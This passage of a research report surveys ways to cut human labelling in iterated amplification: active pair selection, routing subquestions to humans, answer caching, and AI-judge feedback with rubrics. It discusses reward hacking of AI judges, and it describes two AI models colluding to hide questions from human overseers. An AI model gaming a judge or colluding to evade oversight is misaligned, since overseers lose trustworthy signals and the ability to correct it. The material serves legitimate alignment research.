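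The task in one prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Part of the benefit may therefore come from not asking people to compare two answers with the same meaning.

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. But the two methods differ in more than which pairs get labels, because information-directed exploration also collects labels on the latest model's responses and updates both models continuously. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

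Online RLHF includes the nudge and the continuous updates but picks pairs at random, so comparing it with the fourth method isolates the effect of selecting pairs. The researchers conclude that online learning and selection each bring large gains. The tenfold figure is for the two combined.

Iterated amplification already collects new human decisions in every round, so it should get some of the benefit of online learning without any change. Dividing its number of decisions by ten would count that benefit twice. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active selection reported two- to fivefold gains on a much narrower range of prompts.

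They also project that 1 million labels with their method would match 1 billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to the results. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so one curve extends about 5 times beyond the data and the other about 5,000 times.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in place of people. It applied one fixed standard and turned its scores into choices with the same formula that the learned reward models assume. People's choices are less regular, and people may also need longer for the comparisons that a selection method picks. If those comparisons took twice as long, a tenfold cut in labels would cut the hours only fivefold.

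The method also selected only responses, not prompts, so every prompt still received a label. In amplification, most of the saving would have to come from deciding which questions people can skip. Asghari and colleagues suggest prompt selection as future work.

### When random choice does as well

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for choosing which pair of answers to judge, and found that choosing the most uncertain pair sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Thirty open models answered each prompt, a rule chose two of the answers, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and separately fine-tuned a language model directly on them, a method known as direct preference optimization. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

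| Answers compared | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are probably among the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

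Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as insignificant. So choosing the most uncertain pair clearly harmed the fine-tuned model and made no reliable difference to the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large gap worked much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons, fine-tuned models beat those trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reduction in comparisons was smaller for reward models.

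The method in the last row of the table used no labels, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. At least some of the gain must therefore come from the contrast between good and bad answers, which a developer can get without a judge. Human labels are more valuable for questions where the better answer isn't obvious, such as how much a faster commute is worth. A rule that favours large predicted gaps will tend to avoid those questions.

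This rule conflicts with the one from Zhao and Jun, who favour close comparisons. The best choice probably depends on whether the labels will train a reward model, which learns from close comparisons where people's preferences change, or a language model, which learns from clear contrasts what to imitate. A mixture may be safer than either extreme. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) found that an equal mix of uncertain comparisons and comparisons between strong candidates needed the fewest queries, though they tested this only on a simple mathematical function.

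A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its mistakes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems but could obtain correct answers to only 20% of them. They labelled each of the others with the model's most common answer. This can fail badly, because training on a common wrong answer makes it more common.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, answering 12 seven times and 15 once. A rule based on uncertainty would probably skip the problem because the model looks confident. But if the correct answer is 15, a correction reverses the training signal for all eight attempts. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this is worth the same as correcting a five-to-three split. If none of the attempts was right, the correction is worth half as much, because it removes a false signal without supplying a good one.

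Nobody can calculate this value before seeing the correct answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict it. Their method also discards a problem if its label looks unreliable and it isn't worth a query. The table shows average scores, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Source of labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
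| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by predicted value, with unreliable problems discarded | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Averaged over the three sizes, labels chosen at random or by uncertainty did slightly worse than no correct answers, apparently because the remaining wrong answers kept misleading the model. The improvement in the fourth row comes partly from discarding bad training data. Selection also contributed, since performance fell when the researchers chose the labels at random and kept the rest of the method. The labels were correct answers to mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier can predict the value of a human judgment.

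Two other tests found little or no benefit. In their 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose the pairs of video clips on which its members' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called their measure of uncertainty crude and said queries should ideally depend on the expected value of the information. These comparisons used synthetic labels based on the true reward, so human inconsistency can't explain the result.

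Ye and Benton compared three ways to choose which of the expert's critiques to use in a proxy's grading prompt. They chose samples at random, samples on which the proxy's own grades varied most, or samples on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert. None of the three made the proxy agree with the expert better than the others did overall. Results differed more between two prompts written from the same samples than between the averages for the selection methods. The pool held only about 100 outputs, and a prompt could use only five to ten of them, so selection might matter more when a proxy trains on thousands of critiques. Choosing by disagreement also required the expert to grade the whole pool first, so it could not have reduced the number of expert evaluations.

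Choosing questions at random may therefore work about as well as selecting them deliberately. A developer should compare the two in a small trial before assuming that selection will save any human time.

### Sending subquestions to the human

In amplification, developers have to decide which subquestions a person works through and which ones X answers alone. One proposal from online discussion trains a second model, the adversary, to predict how far X's answer is from the one the amplified human would give. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

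1. The human splits a question into two subquestions.
2. X answers both, and the adversary predicts the error in each answer.
3. The human works through the subquestion with the larger predicted error, splitting it further if necessary. X's answer to the other one stands.
4. The human reads both answers, then either gives a final answer or asks two more subquestions.
5. X trains on the resulting answers, and the adversary trains on the errors that came to light.

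Later, H' takes over from the human wherever the predicted error is low enough.

One critic objected that exactly one subquestion goes to the human each time, even if X is right about both or wrong about both. The critic suggested deciding separately whether to send each subquestion to the human, with a probability that rises with the predicted error. Suppose the adversary gives X's answers about usefulness, cost and risks a 10%, 50% and 20% chance of being wrong, and the developers send each subquestion to the human with that probability. On average, the human then gets 0.8 subquestions. At four decisions each, these add an average of 3.2 decisions to the four at the top, compared with 12 if the human worked through all three.

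A probability works better than a fixed cutoff when the adversary wrongly rates X's answers about usefulness as safe. A cutoff might never send one of these answers to the human, so the adversary would not learn of its mistake, whereas a 10% probability still sends about one in ten. The adversary will be unreliable early in training, so people should work through most subquestions at first.

The probabilities have a large effect on the total because the same choice recurs at every level. With four subquestions per question and a 10% chance of sending each one to the human, a question takes about 8 human decisions however deep the tree goes. With a 30% chance, it takes about 40 decisions at depth five and 136 at depth ten. At 30%, each question sends 1.2 subquestions to the human on average, and the work keeps growing with depth whenever this average exceeds one. Both totals are still far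 below the 2,729 and 2.8 million decisions that all-human trees of the same depths require.

An adversary could also help people find mistakes. The full depth-five tree contains 1,365 questions, but a perfect adversary would lead a reviewer from a wrong final answer to its source in five steps.

The proposal came with no experiments, and its author expected several problems. If X becomes much stronger than the adversary, the adversary may miss its errors. This might be less likely if each model could consult the other. More seriously, if both models had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep certain questions away from the human. X might also misbehave only on inputs that the adversary has no practical way to find. The author regarded the last two problems as unsolved. Developers could make such cooperation harder by giving every subquestion some minimum chance of reaching a person,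 regardless of what the adversary predicts, but at a 1% minimum the human would still miss nearly all the questions the models tried to hide.

### Errors near the top of the tree

None of the selection experiments above involved a tree of subquestions. In a tree, the likelihood of an error is not enough to decide where a person should look, because some errors never affect the final answer. A better score would be

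priority = chance of error × chance that the error changes the final answer × harm if it does / minutes of human time

Suppose an error has a 50% chance of changing the answer one level up. X's answer about total cost, one level below the top, has a 10% chance of being wrong, so there is a 5% chance that it makes the final answer wrong. An answer about spare parts, four levels down, has a 40% chance of being wrong but only a 2.5% chance of making the final answer wrong. If the harm and the checking time are the same for both, the person should check total cost first, even though X is four times as likely to be wrong about spare parts.

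Mistakes in splitting the question can do even more damage, because a missing subquestion can make the final answer wrong even if every answer lower down is correct. This is a reason to have people make more of the decisions near the top, particularly the choice of subquestions.

Discounting deep errors is reasonable only when they are isolated. If X underestimates every construction cost by 20%, the errors add up on the way to the top. An error in a single forecast that many branches use, such as population growth, also adds up. In training, a subquestion that recurs in thousands of trees may be worth putting to a person even if it has little effect on any one of them.

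Developers can estimate how much errors in subanswers affect final answers without using any human time. They can replace a subanswer with a plausible wrong one, let H' and X finish the transcript, and record how often the final answer changes. The estimate will be too low if H' tends to ignore subanswers that a person would have taken seriously, so developers would need to check it against some transcripts that people complete.

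## Reusing answers to subquestions

Many questions share subquestions. For example, two transit comparisons for the same city may both need a forecast of population growth, and a person who has worked through it once shouldn't have to do so again. Ought described using memoization to avoid this repeated work. The system saves every response the human gives, along with the workspace, which is everything the human could see at the time. Before asking the human anything, it checks for a saved response to the same workspace and reuses it if it finds one.

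A stored decision can be reused only if the workspace matches exactly. A workspace contains the question, the subquestions so far and any visible answers, so the store holds one decision for each step of a transcript. In iterated amplification, this makes later decisions harder to reuse. If a copy of X words its cost estimate differently the second time, the workspace no longer matches and the human has to decide again.

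Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for splitting questions, works this way. In each workspace the user can ask a subquestion, write a note, reveal hidden text or reply. When the same workspace comes up again, Patchwork repeats what the user did. This assumes that the user always takes the same action in the same workspace, but real people are less consistent. If one person values an hour of commuting time at $10 and another at $20, Patchwork will keep whichever figure came first and reuse it each time that workspace comes up.

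Ought also built Mosaic, a web app in which several people split questions together, but it had no automation. In Ought's 2018 experiments with Mosaic, reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them. This difference shows how much work there is to save, but not how much of it a store of answers would save.

### 729 questions about one function

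The wildcard task from the 2018 experiments is simple enough that the saving can be calculated exactly. A fixed function gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six 0s and 1s. A question is a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star can be either digit, and the answer is the sum of the function's values over all matching strings. Each position in a pattern can be 0, 1 or a star, so there are 3⁶ = 729 questions.

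The program fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. It handles each new pattern the same way until no blanks remain, so a pattern with w blanks takes 2^(w+1) − 1 calls, including the call for the pattern itself.

| Blanks | Patterns | Calls for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 1 | 192 | 3 | 576 |
| 2 | 240 | 7 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 160 | 15 | 2,400 |
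| 4 | 60 | 31 | 1,860 |
| 5 | 12 | 63 | 756 |
| 6 | 1 | 127 | 127 |
| All | 729 | | 7,463 |

With a shared store, each pattern takes one call, so the total falls from 7,463 to 729.

Some of these calls need no human decision, because in the setup of Christiano and colleagues, the function's value for a single string is a basic fact that the overseer can look up. Excluding these lookups, the overseer splits a pattern 3,367 times without a store and 665 times with one. Each split takes three decisions (two subquestions and a sum), so the store reduces the number of human decisions from 10,101 to 1,995.

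The store saves nothing on the first question, because repeatedly splitting the pattern with six blanks produces 126 other patterns, all different. But if the next question is `*0****`, it splits into `00****` and `10****`, and the store already has the sums for both. The saving therefore depends on people asking many questions about the same facts, since a new function makes all the stored sums useless.

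### Hiding content behind pointers

The 665 splits all apply the same procedure to different patterns. A store can take advantage of this if it hides the patterns from the human. Ought proposed hiding them with pointers, which are references such as #1 that stand for content without showing it. The human can reveal the content or pass the pointer on without looking at the content. A decision made without revealing the content can't depend on it, so the store can reuse that decision whatever the content is.

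Ought's example is finding the length of a list. The question is "What is the length of list #1?", and the human first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the human replies 0. Otherwise, the human asks for the rest of the list after its first item, then for the length of the rest, then for 1 plus that length, and replies with the result. The human never needs to see the items or the numbers. These six decisions are enough for a list of any length. A list of 1,000 items takes 5,002 actions, and the store can supply all but the first six. (Checking whether a list is empty and adding 1 need a few decisions of their own.)

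The wildcard task works similarly. By my count of the steps above, nine decisions cover every pattern and every function, not counting the decisions needed to find a blank and add two numbers.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested how far this reuse extends with Affable, the successor to Patchwork. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. After he had worked through two short expressions, Affable could evaluate every later one using the stored actions. It could also export these actions as program code, and Elkins checked them by reading the code, which developers can't do with H'.

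A human who sees a pointer instead of the content may miss something important. A person could decide how to answer "Which of #1 and #2 costs less in total?" without revealing either transit design, and their decision to ask about construction and maintenance would apply to every pair of designs. But if one design reuses an old railway line, a person who had seen this might have asked about the condition of the track. Choosing what to ask conveys part of the objective, so hiding the content can reduce the number of decisions needed but also lose some of the information about the objective that those decisions were meant to provide.

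Irrelevant details cause the opposite problem by preventing matches. If each workspace shows its remaining budget of human calls, a question with 14 calls left doesn't match the same question with 15. Ought expected this to reduce reuse substantially, and suggested rounding budgets to the nearest power of 10 or hiding them behind pointers. Without budgets, stored actions can keep triggering one another in an endless loop. Patchwork had no budgets, so it needed an explicit check to prevent this.

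### Meta-execution

Pointers don't help when a question's wording is new. For example, a person has to read "How would each design cope with a flood?" before choosing a subquestion. Ought concluded that storage can never fully automate responses in new contexts without a further step called meta-execution.

In meta-execution, the human gets the question "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of seeing the workspace directly. Here, #1 is the workspace broken into nested pointers. One pointer leads to the first word of the question and another to the remaining words, and each word leads to its letters. The human asks about these parts, for example whether the question compares two things and what property it compares. These questions are answered in other workspaces, and the answers together determine the action.

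Nobody reads the whole question, so each stored decision applies to any question that has the same relevant parts. With enough stored decisions, the system could choose subquestions about floods even if no human had ever considered a question about floods. Affable could evaluate new expressions without meta-execution because every question had the same wording and only the hidden expression changed.

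The disadvantage is that people must make more decisions at first. If choosing one action takes, say, 50 smaller decisions, a transcript with five actions takes 250 human decisions until the store can supply some of them. Ought expected this extra work to last a long time and preferred to get the basic system running first, since developers could add meta-execution later without losing much.

### Looser matching and distillation

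An exact store reuses an answer only when two workspaces are identical, so it treats "Which design is cheaper?" and "Which design costs less?" as different questions. Ought suggested training a model to recognise when two questions probably mean the same thing. This would allow more reuse, but at the risk of returning the answer to a different question.

Distillation goes further still, by training a neural network to answer the questions. Christiano and colleagues compare methods like theirs to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and saves the result in a table, except that the network replaces the table. The wildcard task has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible functions, too many for any table, so X has to generalise from the ones it meets in training. But X can get a question wrong even if the human once answered it correctly, whereas an exact store would get it right.

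X can already answer repeated questions, so memoization should save less human work in iterated amplification than in an all-human tree. In the example run, people work through 100,000 sampled questions per round, and the developers can remove duplicates from the sample. Memoization would mainly save people from repeating decisions from one round to the next, such as which subquestion to ask first about a familiar kind of problem.

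Christiano and colleagues also had X process each set of facts once and reuse the result for many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. This saved computation but no human judgments, because the overseer never had to process the whole set of facts.

### Measured hit and error rates

Companies that run language models already reuse answers to similar questions. A semantic cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the closest stored question. If the two questions are similar enough, the cache returns the stored answer, which counts as a hit. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer.

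Most caches use one similarity threshold for every question. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, examined 45,000 classification prompts and found that correct and incorrect matches had heavily overlapping similarity scores. Their own cache learns a separate rule for each stored question and lets the developer choose a maximum error rate, δ. If p is the estimated chance that a stored answer is right, the cache can return it with a probability of up to

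δ / (1 − p)

If the error limit is 1% and a stored answer has a 95% chance of being right, the cache reuses that answer only one time in five. The other four times it asks the model, which also shows whether the stored answer was right. Schroeder and colleagues report up to 12.5 times as many cache hits as earlier methods and error rates up to 26 times lower.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) compares vCache with the paper's own method, Surplus, on three public collections of questions. Surplus shares evidence among differently worded versions of a question. The table shows the percentage of questions each cache answered from its store.

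| Questions | vCache, 0.5% error limit | vCache, 1% | vCache, 2% | Surplus, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 8.4 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 25.5 |
| Classification prompts | 9.8 | 17.4 | 33.7 | 25.5 |
| Web searches | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

vCache was more cautious than it had to be, with actual error rates of only 12% to 55% of the limit. A fixed threshold of 0.97 reused answers for 23.2% of web searches but exceeded the 1% limit. *MVR-cache* (2026) also reports more hits than vCache at the same limit, though its method has to train an additional model first.

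Reuse can be much more common when questions share a fixed form. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) adapts stored responses to new details, much as a pointer lets a decision be reused for new content. On synthetic prompts that differed only in such details, the hit rate was over 97%, and about 2% of hits were wrong. When the verbs varied too, the hit rate fell to 84% and errors became more frequent.

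All these figures measure saved model calls, not saved human labor. vCache compares an answer with at least four new ones before reusing it, and each comparison takes a web service one model call. If a human had to supply the new answers, the original transcript and four more would take 25 decisions before the first answer could be reused. Few subquestions in a varied training set are likely to recur that often.

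vCache's error rate also measures only whether a stored answer matches what the model would have written. If the model would make the same mistake again, the cache counts the mistake as correct.

### Stale answers

A correct answer may become wrong after the system stores it. Zhou, Rong and colleagues measured this in *Many Steps into One* (2026), using questions that took two to four steps to answer from a database of facts. They changed some of the facts along the way and compared several ways of reusing earlier work. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

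| What the system reuses | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Stale answers per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 3.26 | 0 |
| Answers, kept indefinitely | 53.4% | 1.45 | 1,290 |
| Answers, kept or dropped by votes | 61.3% | 1.75 | 967 |
| Answers, tested first and dropped when facts change | 64.8% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Plans, carried out again each time | 63.9% | 1.45 | 95 |

Reuse raised accuracy because the system saved only work it had verified, while the model often made mistakes when it started from scratch. Storing the plan instead of the answer reduced stale answers by more than 90% with the same number of model calls. A human's choice of subquestions is also a kind of plan, so developers could store how people split questions and ask X for fresh subanswers.

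The voting rule adds a point when a stored answer proves right and removes one when it proves wrong. This reacts too slowly, because an entry that used to fail 5% of the time and now fails 25% of the time still gains points on average. Zhou and colleagues calculate that in that case one failure should count as much as about seven successes. Their best results also relied on notices of every change and an exact way to verify answers, which value judgments about a transit system don't have.

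In iterated amplification, answers can also go stale because X improves, even when no facts change. Ought suggested marking every workspace that used a changed answer as stale, so that a person would revisit it. If 1,000 workspaces had used the same population forecast, correcting it once would give people 1,000 workspaces to revisit.

### Wrong entries and mistaken matches

When many questions use the same store, a single wrong entry can affect all of them. In the wildcard task, a wrong sum for `00000*` would make 32 of the 729 answers wrong. Without a store, a single mistake would affect only the question the overseer was working on. But a shared entry is easier to fix, since correcting it prevents the error in every later question.

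In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), a language model approves matches between questions and stored answers in the background, and later questions use the approved matches. The paper gives a limit for the error rate this adds, which is at most the model's rate of wrong approvals multiplied by the share of questions answered from approved matches. If the model wrongly approves 2% of matches and 30% of questions use them, the limit is 0.6%. That may be acceptable for separate questions, but a tree combines many answers. If each tree had 100 subquestions and errors occurred independently at that rate, 45% of trees would contain at least one added error.

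Similarly worded subquestions can also need different answers in different contexts. The answer to "Is this price acceptable?" may differ between a large city and a small town. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) describes a cache for conversations that compares the last five user messages as well as the current one. A system for subquestions could likewise compare their parent questions.

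The human could instead include the relevant context in the subquestion. Ought's *Factored Cognition* aimed for contributions that depend little on context. A question that names the city and its transport budget is harder to confuse with another, but it is also less likely to match anything in the store.

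## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

A store of answers saves human decisions only when a question recurs. AI feedback, meaning labels that an AI model gives instead of a human, can also cover questions that nobody has worked through. H' acts in a person's place too, but it learns what to do from that person's transcripts. With AI feedback, developers describe what they want in words and have an existing language model apply the description:

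1. People write principles, which are general instructions such as "choose the less harmful response", or a rubric with a weight for each criterion.
2. The model in training answers a set of prompts.
3. Another model, the judge, reads the instructions and either compares two answers or scores one.
4. The developers train a reward model on the judge's verdicts, or use the verdicts directly as rewards.

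In the transit case, people might give the AI judge a principle of preferring recommendations that account for riders without cars. They then don't have to read each answer, but they still have to decide that those riders matter, and they should check that the judge applies the principle as intended.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 principles, which they chose in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes.

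In the first stage, a helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. A new model learned from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model gave two answers to each prompt, and a judge chose the less harmful one, again according to a randomly chosen principle. A reward model learned from these choices and from human labels for helpfulness.

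| Part of the work | Supplied by people | Supplied by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | 0 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to test the trained models | 18,409 | 0 |

People therefore still supplied 43% of the comparisons used in training. They also wrote the example critiques and comparisons that showed the models what to do.

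Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human labels came from an earlier project in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection. AI feedback does have a practical advantage when developers change their minds like this, because they can rewrite a principle and run the judge again instead of paying for a new set of human labels.

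Too much training made the assistant harsh, or led it to tell users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewording the principles and picking one at random for each label. When the judge reasoned step by step, it gave its preferred answer a probability close to 100%, and limiting this to 60% also improved the assistant's behaviour.

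### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels for the same three tasks. The AI labels came from the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. Only people evaluated the results.

| Task | AI labels that matched the human label | Result with human labels | Result with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
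| Summaries | 78% | Preferred to the starting model 73% of the time | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | 69% | Preferred to the starting model 64% of the time | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | 72% | 76% of responses harmless | 88% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, evaluators liked the two kinds of model equally. On all three tasks, the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries). So a reward model can be less accurate at predicting human choices and still train a model that evaluators like as much.

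Small improvements in the labels may still matter. Better instructions for the judge raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. This test compared only two models, so it is weak evidence.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They calculated the first figure from GPT-4's prices, assuming two runs of the judge per label, and took the second from the price list of a commercial labelling service. Neither includes the cost of training labellers or setting up the judge. Both prices date from 2023, so the elevenfold difference is only a rough guide to what developers would pay now.

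The judge can also score every answer during training, without a reward model. Evaluators preferred summaries from this method 60% of the time over summaries from a method that trained a reward model on the same small judge's labels. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't go out of date as the policy's answers change.

### Rubrics

According to Lambert, AI feedback began with choices between pairs of responses and later grew to include rewards based on rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric and had a judge decide whether a response met each criterion. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

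reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here is an invented rubric for the transit question, with the weights that they used for essential, important and optional criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one of the two designs | 1.0 | Yes |
| Compares total costs, including maintenance | 1.0 | Yes |
| Identifies riders whom each design serves badly | 0.7 | No |
| Compares construction times | 0.3 | Yes |

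This response scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. OpenAI models wrote most of the rubrics, guided by a reference answer to each prompt. In a separate test, the researchers compared these rubrics with ones written by physicians. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

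| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, just a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own when it had reference answers. Without them, its rubrics did hardly any better than a judge that had only the reference answers. The human work of providing reference answers may therefore be hard to remove, which is a problem for iterated amplification because its hardest questions have no reference answers.

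GPT-4o-mini judged the responses both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could also score well there. On a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend much less on the judge, rubrics improved on direct scoring by at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Rubrics need many judgments because the judge scores every response. Each of 20,000 prompts had 16 responses, so one pass through the prompts takes 320,000 judgments. At the 2023 prices above, these would cost about $19,000 from an AI, $214,000 from ordinary labellers, and much more from physicians.

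Developers use rubrics even when they can check the final answer automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubric rewards beat using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the answer is correct.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A cheap label with a systematic error can be a worse purchase than an expensive label with a random one. Suppose developers collect comparisons of answers to many kinds of question, and the reward model learns whichever preference most of the labels support for each kind. For 80% of the kinds, people choose the better answer 75% of the time and an AI judge does so 90% of the time. For the other 20%, the shorter answer is better. People still choose it 60% of the time, but the judge tends to favour length and chooses it only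 40% of the time. (The percentages are invented, and the prices are those from 2023.)

A single AI label is right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a single human label, so the AI judge looks more accurate as well as cheaper.

| Labels for each kind of question | Cost, human | Kinds learned correctly, human | Cost, AI | Kinds learned correctly, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.67 | 72% | $0.06 | 80% |
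| 11 | $7.37 | 92% | $0.66 | 85% |
| 101 | $67.67 | Over 99% | $6.06 | 80% |

The developers should buy 11 AI labels if they have 67 cents to spend on each kind of question, and 11 human labels if they have about $7. Buying 101 AI labels gives a worse result than buying 11 because the extra labels make the reward model more likely to learn the judge's mistake. Among the kinds of question where the judge is biased, the majority is still right by chance for a quarter of them with 11 labels, but for only 2% with 101.

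A developer who measures only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this problem. To find it, the developer must already suspect that length matters and measure accuracy separately for each kind of question.

A judge's systematic errors are harmful only when they depend on something that the policy can change, such as the length of an answer. If a judge gives every answer five points too many, the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

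### How training makes a judge's errors worse

The example holds the share of difficult cases at 20%, but a policy in training will produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first compared several judges with a panel of three leading models from different developers. The table shows the percentage of all criteria on which each judge disagreed with the panel.

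| Judge | Medicine: undeserved credit | Medicine: missed credit | Science: undeserved credit | Science: missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All three judges were too generous more often than too strict, which suggests that their errors were at least partly systematic.

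The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and looked at criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. In medicine, the whole panel rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% by the end of training. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

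Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with a similar policy, which is another reason to treat their HealthBench scores with caution.

A better judge gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits but made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the answer supplied only some of the things a criterion required. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim the answer only implied, or for an answer on roughly the right topic.

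A better judge also cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges given the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The invented transit rubric has the same weakness, because none of its criteria penalises a false cost estimate.

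Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem by giving a judge a known bias. They treat its score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. This is large, since they counted a response as successful if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. It did so sooner when good answers were already more likely to have the feature. In the other two cases, the feature was probably too rare in the policy's answers for the policy to learn to exploit it.

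Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with one. A judge's natural biases may be much weaker than this bonus, but the result shows that a bias can make useful training harmful. The harm may also be hard to notice, since some of the affected models lost little on a general benchmark marked by another AI judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second judge gave higher scores for some of the same features.

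Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the policy can't specialise in one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

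### Order, length and a model's own answers

An AI judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often it chose the same position both times.

| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Largest PaLM 2 | 18% | 78.0% |
| Middle-sized | 21% | 73.8% |
| Smallest | 56% | 62.7% |

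When the largest model was inconsistent, it nearly always favoured the first summary, while the smaller ones favoured the second. The remedy was to average the results from both orders, which doubles the number of model calls but largely cancels the bias. These models are from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's judges, but running a judge in both orders is still an easy precaution.

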